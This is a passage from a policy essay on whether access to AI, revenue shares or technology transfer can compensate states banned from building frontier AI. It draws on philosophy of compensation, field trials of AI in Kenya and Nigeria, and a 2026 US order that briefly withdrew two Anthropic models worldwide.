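Gabriel and Kasirzadeh open with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented the obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations because it was good for business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Few people would now defend the Chamberlens, but it is less obvious that Volvo was only doing its duty, since it had paid for the work and might fairly have charged a royalty.

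The case for inventors is that they spend the money, do the work and take the risk, so they acquire a right to the rewards, including the right to keep others out. Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept much of this. They think everyone can have a claim to something significant while inventors have a claim to more, and that those who contribute most may deserve the largest return. They reject only an exclusive right to the benefits. They also doubt that anyone has explained how one person's invention could oblige everyone else to leave it alone.

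A ban makes exclusive claims even harder to defend. The Chamberlens lost their advantage after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, independently invented a similar instrument and demonstrated it publicly in 1723. A restricted state is not allowed to do what Palfijn did. If the builders charged monopoly prices, some of their profit would come from the ban rather than from anyone's ingenuity, and the usual arguments for rewarding inventors would not apply to that part.

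A more practical worry is that companies expecting to give most of the benefits away might invest less, leaving less to share. The UN Committee agrees that patents encourage research, but observes that high prices have kept poor people from essential medicines. One remedy it mentions is a "market entry reward", which pays for successful research separately from sales. A similar reward could give an AI developer a good return even if the developer supplied restricted states at close to cost. Incentives are therefore a reason to limit the share and collect it carefully, but not to set it at zero.

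### Restoring a position and changing it

Compensation restores an earlier position, whereas redistribution changes it. Goodin (1995), in *Compensation and redistribution*, starts from the apparent conflict between them: if justice requires us to put people back where they were, it seems to forbid us to move them. A court awarding compensation does not consider whether the victim needs the money. In an earlier and fuller version of the essay, in Chapman (1991), *Compensatory Justice*, Goodin points out that someone who sprays graffiti on Standard Oil's petrol pumps has to pay for the cleaning, however rich the company is and however dubious the methods Rockefeller used to build it.

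France could therefore have a claim to compensation for a lost AI industry even though it is rich, while Paraguay could have a claim to a share of AI's benefits even if the ban cost it nothing. If negotiators combined the two claims into a single sum, no one could tell whether either had been met.

Goodin denies that the two kinds of payment conflict. He argues that compensation exists so people can carry on with plans they reasonably based on things staying as they were. Redistribution need not disturb such plans if the government announces it well ahead, as it does with income tax. On this account, a company that had already spent years on a frontier project would have a strong claim, and a country that had never thought of building would have a weak one. But the expectations must also be morally reasonable. Goodin would not compensate thieves who lose their loot or monopolists who lose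 a privileged position in the market, so builders could not demand compensation merely because they had to share the gains a ban had brought them.

Elizabeth Anderson, who replied to Goodin in Chapman's collection, thinks that compensation restores people to the position they held after any redistribution that justice required. If someone burns the crop of a farmer who received land under a reform, the farmer can claim full damages, and the arsonist may not pay less on the grounds that the land once belonged to a landlord. Applied to AI, this suggests that a state's just share of the benefits is part of its starting position, and that only benefits beyond that share count as compensation. Goodin and Anderson both cite the taxation of compensation payments as evidence, but he concludes that the payments restore people's position before redistribution, while she concludes that they restore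 the position after it.

Anderson's argument does not quite cover AI benefits. She describes redistribution that has already happened, and says that compensation generally restores an actual state of affairs, not a hypothetical one. No country yet receives a just share of the world's AI income. Extending her argument to AI therefore requires adding that a debtor may not benefit from having failed to pay. That seems right, but the argument then depends on whether the builders owe the share.

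### Three baselines and one package

A package's baseline is the situation we compare it with. Suppose a restricted state would have a national income of 100 without advanced AI. This figure and any derived from it are invented and net of costs.

| What the state is compared with | Income index | Value of a package that brings it to 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying access on the open market | 108 | 5 |
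| Being free to build, in expectation | 110 | 3 |
| Having the share that justice would give it anyway | 112 | 1 |

Building states will prefer 108 as the baseline. It is roughly what a state would have without an agreement if it did not build, so it is a fair prediction for a country such as Paraguay, which almost certainly would not build. For a state that might build, it leaves out the option to build, which the package is supposed to pay for. Builders may also be tempted to use 100, which makes the package look worth 13. That comparison would be right only if the state could not buy access without the agreement. Even then, if it could not buy because the builders refused to sell to states that rejected the ban, the builders would be taking credit for relieving a hardship they had caused.

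A restricted state with some capacity of its own will prefer 110, which reflects the ordinary idea of compensation: the state should end up no worse off than if nobody had imposed the ban. The figure is an average. If the state has a one-in-four chance of building successfully and reaching 116, and otherwise buys access and ends at 108, its expected income is

0.25 × 116 + 0.75 × 108 = 110.

A state that is free to build can also choose not to, so this baseline cannot be lower than the market one. For Paraguay the two are nearly the same. For a state that would have succeeded in building, a package that brings it to 113 looks adequate at signing but turns out to be three points too small.

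People who accept the arguments for a universal share will insist on 112 as the baseline, and the governments of poorer restricted states presumably will too. On their view, four of the five points that the package adds to the market outcome were already owed, and only the fifth compensates for the ban.

The disagreement resembles an old one about rescue. Someone who charges a drowning woman for an easy rescue leaves her better off than if she had drowned, but worse off than if she had received the help she was entitled to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* observe that throwing her overboard would clearly violate her rights, but that it is uncertain whether refusing to save her would. Those who regard sharing AI as generosity rather than a duty will reject 112 for the same reason they would let the rescuer charge. Nozick would reject it too, because he measures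 disadvantage against what is normal rather than what is just.

If there is a duty to share, however, even a baseline of 112 may be too low, because a state might be entitled both to its share and to the freedom to build. In the example, that freedom adds two points to what the state can get on the market. If it also added two points to the just share, the baseline would be 114 and the package would leave the state a point short. It would probably add less, because a state already well supplied with AI has less to gain from making its own. But if it added more than one point, there would be no payment left.

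The right baseline depends partly on what one wants to know. A finance minister deciding whether to sign needs to know what will happen otherwise, and if nobody is going to deliver what is owed, 113 is a real improvement on 108 or 110. A building state that wants to say it has compensated others for the ban has to meet a stricter test. For a state able to build, the baseline should be at least 110, or 112 or a little more if the universal claim is sound.

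### Would markets spread the benefits anyway?

The benefits of AI may spread without anyone arranging it, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. Dennis and colleagues consider the objection that benefit sharing is redundant because companies want customers and software is easy to distribute. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open model Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models was falling quickly. They add that most people will almost certainly not need to develop their own AI system to benefit from one.

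Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that ordinary sales can satisfy the universal claim where prices do not keep people out, and that markets have already spread consumer AI widely. But they also report that in 2024, a month's moderate use of a leading model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through the developer's own service cost about $18, which was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have changed since, so these percentages are a poor guide to the present. Lower prices do not help people who cannot get online, though, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that two billion people still lack internet access. They doubt that markets will build the missing infrastructure or design systems for people who have little money to spend.

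Even if the objection is right, it also undermines the exchange. If the open market would bring the state in the example to 112, a package that brings it to 113 is worth only one point, even on the baseline that building states prefer. Those states cannot argue both that markets will meet everyone's needs and that access is generous payment for giving up the right to build.

The ban would also remove competitors, which would weaken the pressure on companies to cut prices and release open models. Suppose the state would have reached 108 by buying in a competitive market but would reach only 105 by buying from the remaining builders. The first three points of any package would then replace what competition would have provided.

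## What does a restricted state lose, and which losses can be made good?

A state banned from building AI would lose more than national income. Even if a benefit package raised its income to what it would have been without the ban, the state could still have fewer people who understand how AI works and less say over how it behaves. Whether anything can make up for these losses depends on what kind they are.

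### Five losses

The easiest loss to measure is income from owning the technology. If French ministries and hospitals buy AI from Mistral, a French developer, more of the profit and tax stays in France than if they buy it from an American company. A ban on building would cost France only part of this income, because the money and the engineers would earn something in other industries. If a French developer would have made €5 billion a year, and the same investment elsewhere would make €3 billion, the ban costs €2 billion a year.

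People also learn skills by building. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, describe India's shortage of advanced AI skills and lack of a coordinated system for monitoring and correcting models after release. An engineer who helps train a model at Sarvam AI, an Indian developer, learns how to clean data in several languages and what to do when a training run goes wrong. Someone who only queries a finished model learns little of this. How much learning a ban would prevent depends on where the limit is set. Forethought's limit, which is far above what GPT-4 needed, would leave an Indian company plenty to practise on and would rule out only the skills specific to the largest runs.

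Whoever trains a model strongly influences the values its answers reflect and which languages it handles well. Suppose a teenager in Delhi asks a chatbot whether to marry someone her parents have rejected. The developer's training choices will affect how much weight the answer gives to her independence and how much to her family. Singh and Sengupta point out that advice acceptable in one culture may be inappropriate in another. Dennis and colleagues worry that most countries will rely on foreign AI for growth and public services with little influence over its development.

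A national model would not necessarily represent the whole nation. According to Singh and Sengupta, India's central government controls AI infrastructure and policy, while individual states often decide questions of language and cultural acceptability. A model that officials in Delhi approved might suit a Tamil speaker in Chennai no better than an American model would.

A restricted state also loses some security and bargaining power. Its defence ministry may want AI to find flaws in the software that runs the power grid before an enemy does. If the state cannot build a capable enough system, it has to show the software to a foreign company or wait for one to release a suitable tool. As for bargaining, suppose a supplier asks $3 billion a year for access, and the state could run its own system, nearly as good, for $2 billion. The supplier will have to lower its price to little more than $2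 billion. If a ban removes the alternative, the price can rise to whatever access is worth to the state, even if the supplier never threatens a cutoff.

Finally, a restricted state loses its standing as an equal among states. Under Forethought's draft treaty, Brazil could stay below the limit and collect its dividend, but it would have no vote on what the project built unless it paid to join. Although Brazil has no frontier developer now, it is free to try to create one. By accepting the treaty, it would agree to leave frontier development to others.

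### Two kinds of compensation

Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, distinguishes two ways of making people as well off as they would have been without a loss. Means-replacing compensation helps them pursue the same aims by other means, as when a blind man gets a sighted assistant to read and write for him. Ends-displacing compensation helps them satisfy other aims instead, as when a bereaved person gets a free Mediterranean cruise. The cruise might conceivably leave the person as well off as before, but with different aims satisfied.

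Economists usually ignore the difference, because they ask only whether a person is indifferent between two outcomes. Goodin replies that there are two kinds of indifference. I may be indifferent between the high road and the low road because both lead to the same town, or between the road to Glasgow and the road to Edinburgh because I would enjoy both cities equally. In the second case, someone who chooses the road for me also chooses my destination.

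In practice, governments mostly try to replace the means people have lost. Goodin cites a British survey of eighteen kinds of financial support for ill and injured people. Only four or five paid anything for pain or lost faculties, and the rest replaced earnings or covered expenses. Governments also provide wheelchair ramps and talking books. No monogamous country lets a blind man take two wives to make up for his blindness, even though he might be happier overall.

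Goodin thinks they are right, because compensation answers the complaint that a policy benefits some people at the expense of others, but a policy can also favour one part of a person's life at the expense of another. Suppose a government closes a carpenter's workshop and pays him enough to be just as happy fishing. He is no worse off overall, but the government has decided that fishing will replace his trade. Goodin objects that this disrupts the continuity of a person's life, and that people should choose their own aims. If someone sells my house without asking me, I can complain even if I would have accepted the price, because I did not accept it.

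Goodin's argument applies only to forced exchanges. An artist may freely sell a painting that nothing could replace. He argues that ends-displacing compensation cannot justify imposing an irreplaceable loss, but he allows that other reasons can. The danger of frontier AI might justify a ban whether or not anyone pays. Governments should still pay ends-displacing compensation when nothing better is available, but they should not use it to excuse a loss they could have prevented. A government can pay £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, but it should not use that figure when deciding whether to buy flak jackets.

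The point about continuity applies poorly to states, because a state does not have a life in the relevant sense and governments regularly abandon their predecessors' projects. The point about choice applies better. If French voters want an AI industry and foreign governments decide that they will have cheaper medicine instead, the medicine does not make up for overriding the voters' choice, even if it is worth as much.

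Whether a payment is means-replacing or ends-displacing compensation, however, depends largely on how one describes the restricted state's aim. A large enough cheque is means-replacing if France wants prosperity, but ends-displacing if it wants a French AI industry. Building states will naturally prefer the broad description and restricted states the narrow one. Goodin's distinction shows what they would be arguing about, but it does not settle who is right.

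### What access, money and technology can replace

A share of AI revenue is the natural replacement for income from ownership, since both are money. The share may still be too small, as Forethought's dividend could well be. Access to AI can also raise incomes by making local firms more productive, but a state that built its own AI would want that gain too.

Money compensates less well for the other losses. Goodin observes that we can compensate the owner of a wrecked car fairly easily, mainly because the owner can use the money to buy another car, rather than because the car has a market price. A ban on building rules out the equivalent purchase. A restricted state could use its share of the revenue to hire engineers, but not to have them train a frontier model.

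A benefit-sharing agreement could help a restricted state develop some of the skills it would otherwise lose, by funding university courses and work on models below the limit. Technology transfer would do more, because engineers who adapt and run a large model themselves learn much of what they would have learned by building one.

An open model is a fairly good replacement for a state's own model when the state wants AI that suits its languages and values. Paraguay, for example, might want a system that speaks good Guaraní, the language of most of its people, and gives advice they find sensible. It could adapt someone else's open model to do this, but if it only had access to a model over the internet, it would have to ask the supplier to make the changes. Singh and Sengupta warn that even a model that starts out under national control can gradually become dependent on foreign services and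 updates. An adapted model will also keep some tendencies from its original training.

Whether access can make up for lost security depends on what a state fears. Access to a good defensive system may protect a power grid as well as a domestic system would, provided the supplier is not the threat. Access cannot replace lost bargaining power against the supplier, though an open model can for as long as it is good enough to be a credible alternative.

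None of the three benefits does much to give a restricted state equal standing. A state that received a generous dividend but had no vote would still be subordinate.

The table shows how far each benefit gives a state another means to the same end. Where the answer is "no", the benefit can at best be ends-displacing compensation, which helps the state pursue different ends instead.

| Loss | Access to models | Revenue share | Technology transfer |
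|---|---|---|---|
| Income from ownership | Partly, through more productive firms | Yes, if large enough | Partly, through firms that run and adapt models |
| Skills learned by building | Only skills in using AI | Partly, by paying for courses and permitted research | Largely, except for frontier training |
| Influence over values and languages | As far as the supplier agrees | Partly, by paying for adaptation | Largely, with an open model |
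| Security and bargaining power | Some security, no bargaining power | Very little | Partly, while the model stays competitive |
| Standing as an equal | No | No | Hardly |

Technology transfer compensates best overall for what a restricted state loses, but building states have the most reason to withhold it. Revenue compensates well for only one of the losses.

### Is there a price?

Even a very large payment might not make up for everything a restricted state loses, because some values may be incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

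The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a persuasive example of two options that are not equally good, even though neither seems better. Someone has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, would beat the musical one. It does not seem to, so the two were not equally good.

Suppose the French government cannot say whether it would rather have €20 billion or keep its freedom to build, and that adding €100 million to the offer would not help it decide. By the same reasoning, €20 billion is not exactly equal in value to what France would give up, and neither is any similar sum. If compensation means an exact equivalent, it may not be possible here.

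Some larger sum might still be plainly more than enough. A government unmoved by another €100 million might well be moved by another €500 billion. Some philosophers think cases like Raz's are merely vague, in the way it can be vague whether a man is bald. Ruth Chang thinks the two careers are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On any of these views, a negotiator could not show that €20 billion was full compensation, but none of them implies that the freedom to build is infinitely valuable.

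Raz also argues, more ambitiously, that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what makes someone capable of it. He uses this to explain why you would probably be indignant if a stranger offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. In his view, people who take the money have chosen a life without that kind of relationship. He does not say that they are irrational, or that companionship is worth more than money. Chang objects that his account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

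When applied to states, this objection seems decisive about technology. No convention requires a proper state to refuse all offers for its AI industry, and governments often trade away powers that look more central to statehood, as France and Germany did when they gave up their own currencies. Equal standing may be different, because a state that openly sold its status as an equal would have trouble claiming to have kept it.

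Goodin's argument requires only that some things are irreplaceable, not that they are incommensurable. He thinks incommensurability makes hard choices look too easy, because if nothing favoured either option, one might as well toss a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the distinction to James Griffin and illustrates it with ice cream. You may clearly prefer two scoops of vanilla to one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. In the same way, a restricted state could be better off with the package, and know it, yet still have lost something that the package did not replace.

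### A homeland or a factory?

Philosophers who write about climate change have considered irreplaceable losses in some detail. Page and Heyward (2017), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, apply Goodin's distinction to people whose lives climate change has disrupted. If a storm kills a farmer's livestock, an international fund can pay for more. If persistent drought forces someone to give up a valued occupation, the best available remedy may be training for a different one. Page and Heyward accept such training as compensation, but consider it inferior and would use it only when nobody can restore or replace what people need to pursue their original goals.

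Page and Heyward also distinguish a means to an end from a constituent, which is part of the end itself. Some Inuit groups hunt caribou for food, and if the caribou decline, shops can provide other food. But in a 2005 petition, Inuit groups also presented the hunt as a large part of what makes their communities distinctive, which shops cannot replace. Page and Heyward suggest listening to how people talk to tell which kind of value is at stake. Someone who values land only for what it provides will describe its useful features, while someone who regards it as a sacred burial site will have much more to say, including how it became sacred and which stories it appears in.

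They doubt that anyone could fully compensate a community for losing such a site. In these cases they would add what they call measures of satisfaction, such as a public apology, a memorial and a commitment not to let the same thing happen again.

Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, takes a harder view of Tuvalu and Kiribati, island states that the sea may eventually cover. Other philosophers have proposed letting the islanders settle abroad, giving them a passport to move to any country they choose, or having polluting states cede land for a new state. Madock replies that these measures restore the rights that a homeland protects but not the homeland itself. A homeland belongs to its people and connects them with their past, and losing it would be a tragedy even if they received an exact copy. On this view, neither means-replacing nor ends-displacing compensation succeeds,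 and an offer of money may add to the injury by treating the homeland as something with a price. Madock would still resettle the islanders, because they need somewhere to live, along with an apology and a truth and reconciliation commission.

This may be too severe. If the islanders could keep their own government and their neighbours in a new territory, it would surely replace more than money would, though Madock is right that it would not replace everything.

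The capacity to build frontier AI is much more like a factory than a homeland. Its chips go out of date within a few years, and nobody would refuse an exact copy of a data centre out of attachment to the original. Madock also concedes that a homeland has its special value only because people have given it meaning, and most restricted states have never had a frontier AI industry to become attached to. Singh and Sengupta mention cultural identity when they explain why governments want their own AI. But they mostly discuss its practical benefits, such as better service in local languages and less exposure to foreign suppliers, and so treat it as a means by Page and Heyward's test.

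The two losses also differ in permanence, and Page and Heyward regard a permanent disruption as worse than a temporary one. A drowned island will not come back, but states can lift a ban on building AI, and a country that had kept its engineers in practice could then start building.

The loss of a say in decisions about AI is harder to fit into this picture. If people govern themselves partly by deciding about the technology that will shape their schools and armies, then taking part in those decisions is part of self-government, as the hunt is part of Inuit culture, and a better supply of AI would not replace it. But this loss looks irreplaceable mainly because access, money and technology are the wrong things to offer for it. A country can take part without building a model alone. When France and Germany adopted the euro, the heads of their central banks got seats on the council that sets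 its interest rates. A vote in a joint AI project might similarly restore much of the influence a state had lost.

### People rather than states

Much of this will seem irrelevant to welfarists, who hold that how well people's lives go is all that ultimately matters, and that a state matters only because of what it does for people. On this view, if access to AI would save many Kenyan children, it would be strange to refuse it so that Kenya could keep the option to build, which it would probably never use.

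The needs are large. Dennis and colleagues report that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and that at the current rate the number will still be 590 million in 2030. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They add that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Some of those patients might have lived if the staff who saw them had received better advice.

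An extra dollar also does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. On a common assumption, its value is proportional to 1/c, where c is what the person consumes in a year. Suppose a ban costs a country $1 billion in profits, which would have gone to investors who each consume $50,000 a year. In return, people who consume $1,000 a year get services worth $100 million to them. The investors' loss comes to

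1,000,000,000 / 50,000 = 20,000

units of welfare, and the poor people's gain to

100,000,000 / 1,000 = 100,000.

By this measure the package does five times as much good as the ban does harm, although its monetary value is only a tenth of the loss from the ban. The figures are invented, but a preference for helping the poor can make a large difference.

Welfarists can use Goodin's distinction against those who worry about lost capacity. A mother in Nairobi wants her child to be healthy. If the local clinic gets an AI system, she has a better means to an end she already had. She never aimed to train a frontier model, so the package displaces none of her aims. It displaces an aim only if Kenya itself has aims. This is a good reply for most citizens of most restricted states, but it does not answer the engineers who wanted to build, or citizens who care about their country's independence for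 its own sake.

The evidence on how access to AI has helped people in poorer countries is encouraging but mixed. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home, and she credits an AI tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

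The tool, AI Consult, runs on an OpenAI model and is used in clinics run by Penda Health. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), researchers from the two companies, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 of the clinics, in which 52 clinical officers used the tool and 51 did not. Experts who reviewed a sample of the records found better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show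 that patients recovered better with AI.

Two weeks is a short time, and an early diagnosis of a heart defect might make no difference until much later. The model, GPT-4o, is also far behind current ones. But a better model may not be enough. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool gave its most serious warning and judged about 92% of its responses mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet the clinical officers followed the advice fully in fewer than a fifth of these cases. The AI cost four cents per patient, so $1 million would cover 25 million consultations, not counting computers, connections and training.

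Results in education are stronger. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues) tested a six-week programme in which Nigerian secondary-school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot. Their scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations, a larger gain than 80% of comparable programmes in developing countries have achieved, according to the World Bank. The test also covered AI and digital skills, which students would almost certainly pick up by using a chatbot for six weeks. In English alone the gain was 0.23 standard deviations, which is still large for so short a programme.

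The best evidence on incomes is less encouraging. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen Kenyan business owners an AI adviser based on GPT-4 and found no clear effect on average revenues or profits. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, revenues and profits rose by 15% among owners who had been doing well but fell by nearly 10% among those who had been struggling, who tended to follow generic or misleading advice. This should trouble a welfarist, because the owners whose profits fell were probably those who needed the money most.

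These studies measure what particular tools did over weeks or months, so they cannot show how AI will affect a country's income over decades. Over that time, the state's losses also become its people's losses. If a supplier can charge more because there is no domestic alternative, clinics have less to spend on nurses. A country whose engineers never learned to build AI may find it harder to adapt it to its own farms. A welfarist has to count these effects too, though they are much harder to measure than test scores.

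The Kenyan and Nigerian programmes did not require anyone to give up the right to build AI, so they are evidence for the value of access, and only indirectly for the value of trading that right for it. If a state that builds AI can improve care in Nairobi for four cents a patient, a welfarist will ask why it should wait for Kenya to sign a treaty. The answer would have to be that the treaty makes people safer, or that the building state will not help without it.

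If one of these answers is right, the welfarist case is strong for a country such as Kenya, where AI could greatly improve services and there is little chance of building a frontier model. The case is weaker for France, which would benefit less from extra access and has a better chance of building one.

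## What happens when the supplier cuts off access?

A clinic that uses an AI model over the internet can do so only while the developer and the developer's government allow it. In June 2026, an order from the American government led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two newest systems from all customers worldwide. The withdrawal is the best evidence so far of how a cutoff might begin and how other governments would react, although it did not test trading the right to build for access, since none of the affected countries had made that trade.

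### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

Late in the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Its central sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence to supply either model to any other country or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. This covered a Canadian working in California and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had about ninety minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented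 a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Officials had also learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

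Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it would obey, but that the reported weakness was narrow and other public models already had the capabilities it exposed. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

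Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. It was slightly less useful than before because a new filter blocked more harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the approved organisations were American, and on 30 June the company was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

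### Who lost access, and how governments reacted

Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Firms using the model through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the order applied to the model's developer. Woodward and Rogoyski add that some businesses had to stop mid-task and that most had no remedy under their contracts.

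Legion, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the U.S. government. It claimed that every day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Carns and Legion both had reason to emphasize the harm, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals had probably come to depend on it. The episode is therefore good evidence of how fast a government can withdraw a model, but not of the damage that would follow after years of reliance.

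Foreign governments were still alarmed. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The European Commission accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to any that discriminated against trusted partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Emmanuel Macron, the French president, appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The G7's discussion of access for "trusted partners" grew out of these complaints.

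Other politicians wanted Europe to build. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. European researchers disagreed about whether that was realistic, and some preferred to secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The European Commission had published the EU's large plan for its own chips, cloud services and data centres on 3 June, nine days before the cutoff, so the plan was not a response to it.

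The governments' answers were to ask for better assurances and to develop something of their own. A restricted state could still ask for assurances, but under a ban it could develop something of its own only below the permitted limit.

### What one short cutoff can prove

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was not aimed at Europe. In its account, American officials were worried about safety and used export controls because they had no other legal tool, and the order mentioned foreigners only because export controls do. That is plausible, since Americans lost the models too. But a French hospital that loses its system suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it, and American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

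The cutoff was also mild. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models all stayed available. A customer could go back to the model it had been using at the start of the month. Losing every advanced model for a year would be a different kind of event, and nothing that happened in June shows how likely that is.

The case does establish that a supplier's wish to keep selling is not enough to guarantee access. Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers and disagreed with the order, but still had to comply within hours. US allies were not exempt at first. Existing law also gave little guidance. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it, and Congress was considering a bill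 to give the department power over remote access. Legion's lawsuit might have tested whether the department already had that power, but the company dropped the suit once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains.

American officials have since intervened again, in smaller ways. In late September the White House asked developers to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). By 11 October the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later it had still not published its framework for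 releasing frontier models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, could not tell whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain is one of the United States' closest allies, so a restricted state with a worse relationship should probably expect less consideration unless the agreement secures it.

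### The hold-up problem

A supplier can also profit from a buyer's dependence without cutting off access. A tax office choosing between two AI suppliers can use each one's offer to negotiate better terms with the other. Five years after signing, it may have rewritten its procedures around one supplier's system and no longer employ the people who used to check returns by hand. If the supplier then raises the price, the tax office will pay anything up to the cost of managing without the system. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which a party that has committed itself to a relationship bargains from a weaker position because leaving has become more expensive.

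In the invented figures used earlier, a restricted state has an income of 113 under the agreement and would have averaged 110 if it had kept the freedom to build. When the two sides first negotiate, the builders can therefore push the state down by at most three points before it prefers to refuse. If the state then relies on foreign AI for years, losing access might reduce its income to 90, which is below the 100 it would have had without advanced AI, because it has let its older ways of working go. It would now rather give up as much as 23 points than lose access. If the supplier demands the equivalent of ten, the state will accept and end up at 103, seven points below the alternative it gave up, even though its access is never cut off.

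A sensible state will prepare for the possibility of losing access. Its tax office, for example, may keep its existing staff or use the new system only for unimportant work. With these precautions, the state benefits less from AI than it would if it trusted the supplier, even if the supplier would never have abused its position.

The supplier's government may want something other than money. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments that control access to ask for limits on technological cooperation with China, security commitments or favourable purchasing rules. They cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. That looks more like ordinary hard bargaining than hold-up, since the Emirates agreed to the terms to gain something new. The June episode is closer to hold-up, but Anthropic was the party in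 the weak position. With its product already launched and its customers waiting, it promised the government early access to future models and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Some of this continued existing work. No foreign government appears to have conceded anything to get Fable 5 back.

A supplier has reason to hold back because it loses revenue during a cutoff and, as Macron argued, loses future customers if it becomes known as unreliable. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that American developers increasingly need foreign revenue, although their government showed in June that it can override them. They also describe how the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, while China built BeiDou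 and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Building a replacement for the lost AI access is expensive, but the possibility that a state will do so gives a supplier some reason to maintain access. An agreement that forbids building removes much of that reason. Even if the ban lapsed as soon as the supplier broke its word, the restricted state would need years to build a replacement, because power and cooling for large data centres take years to install and experienced researchers are scarce. During those years the supplier would keep most of its advantage.

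### How likely would a cutoff have to be?

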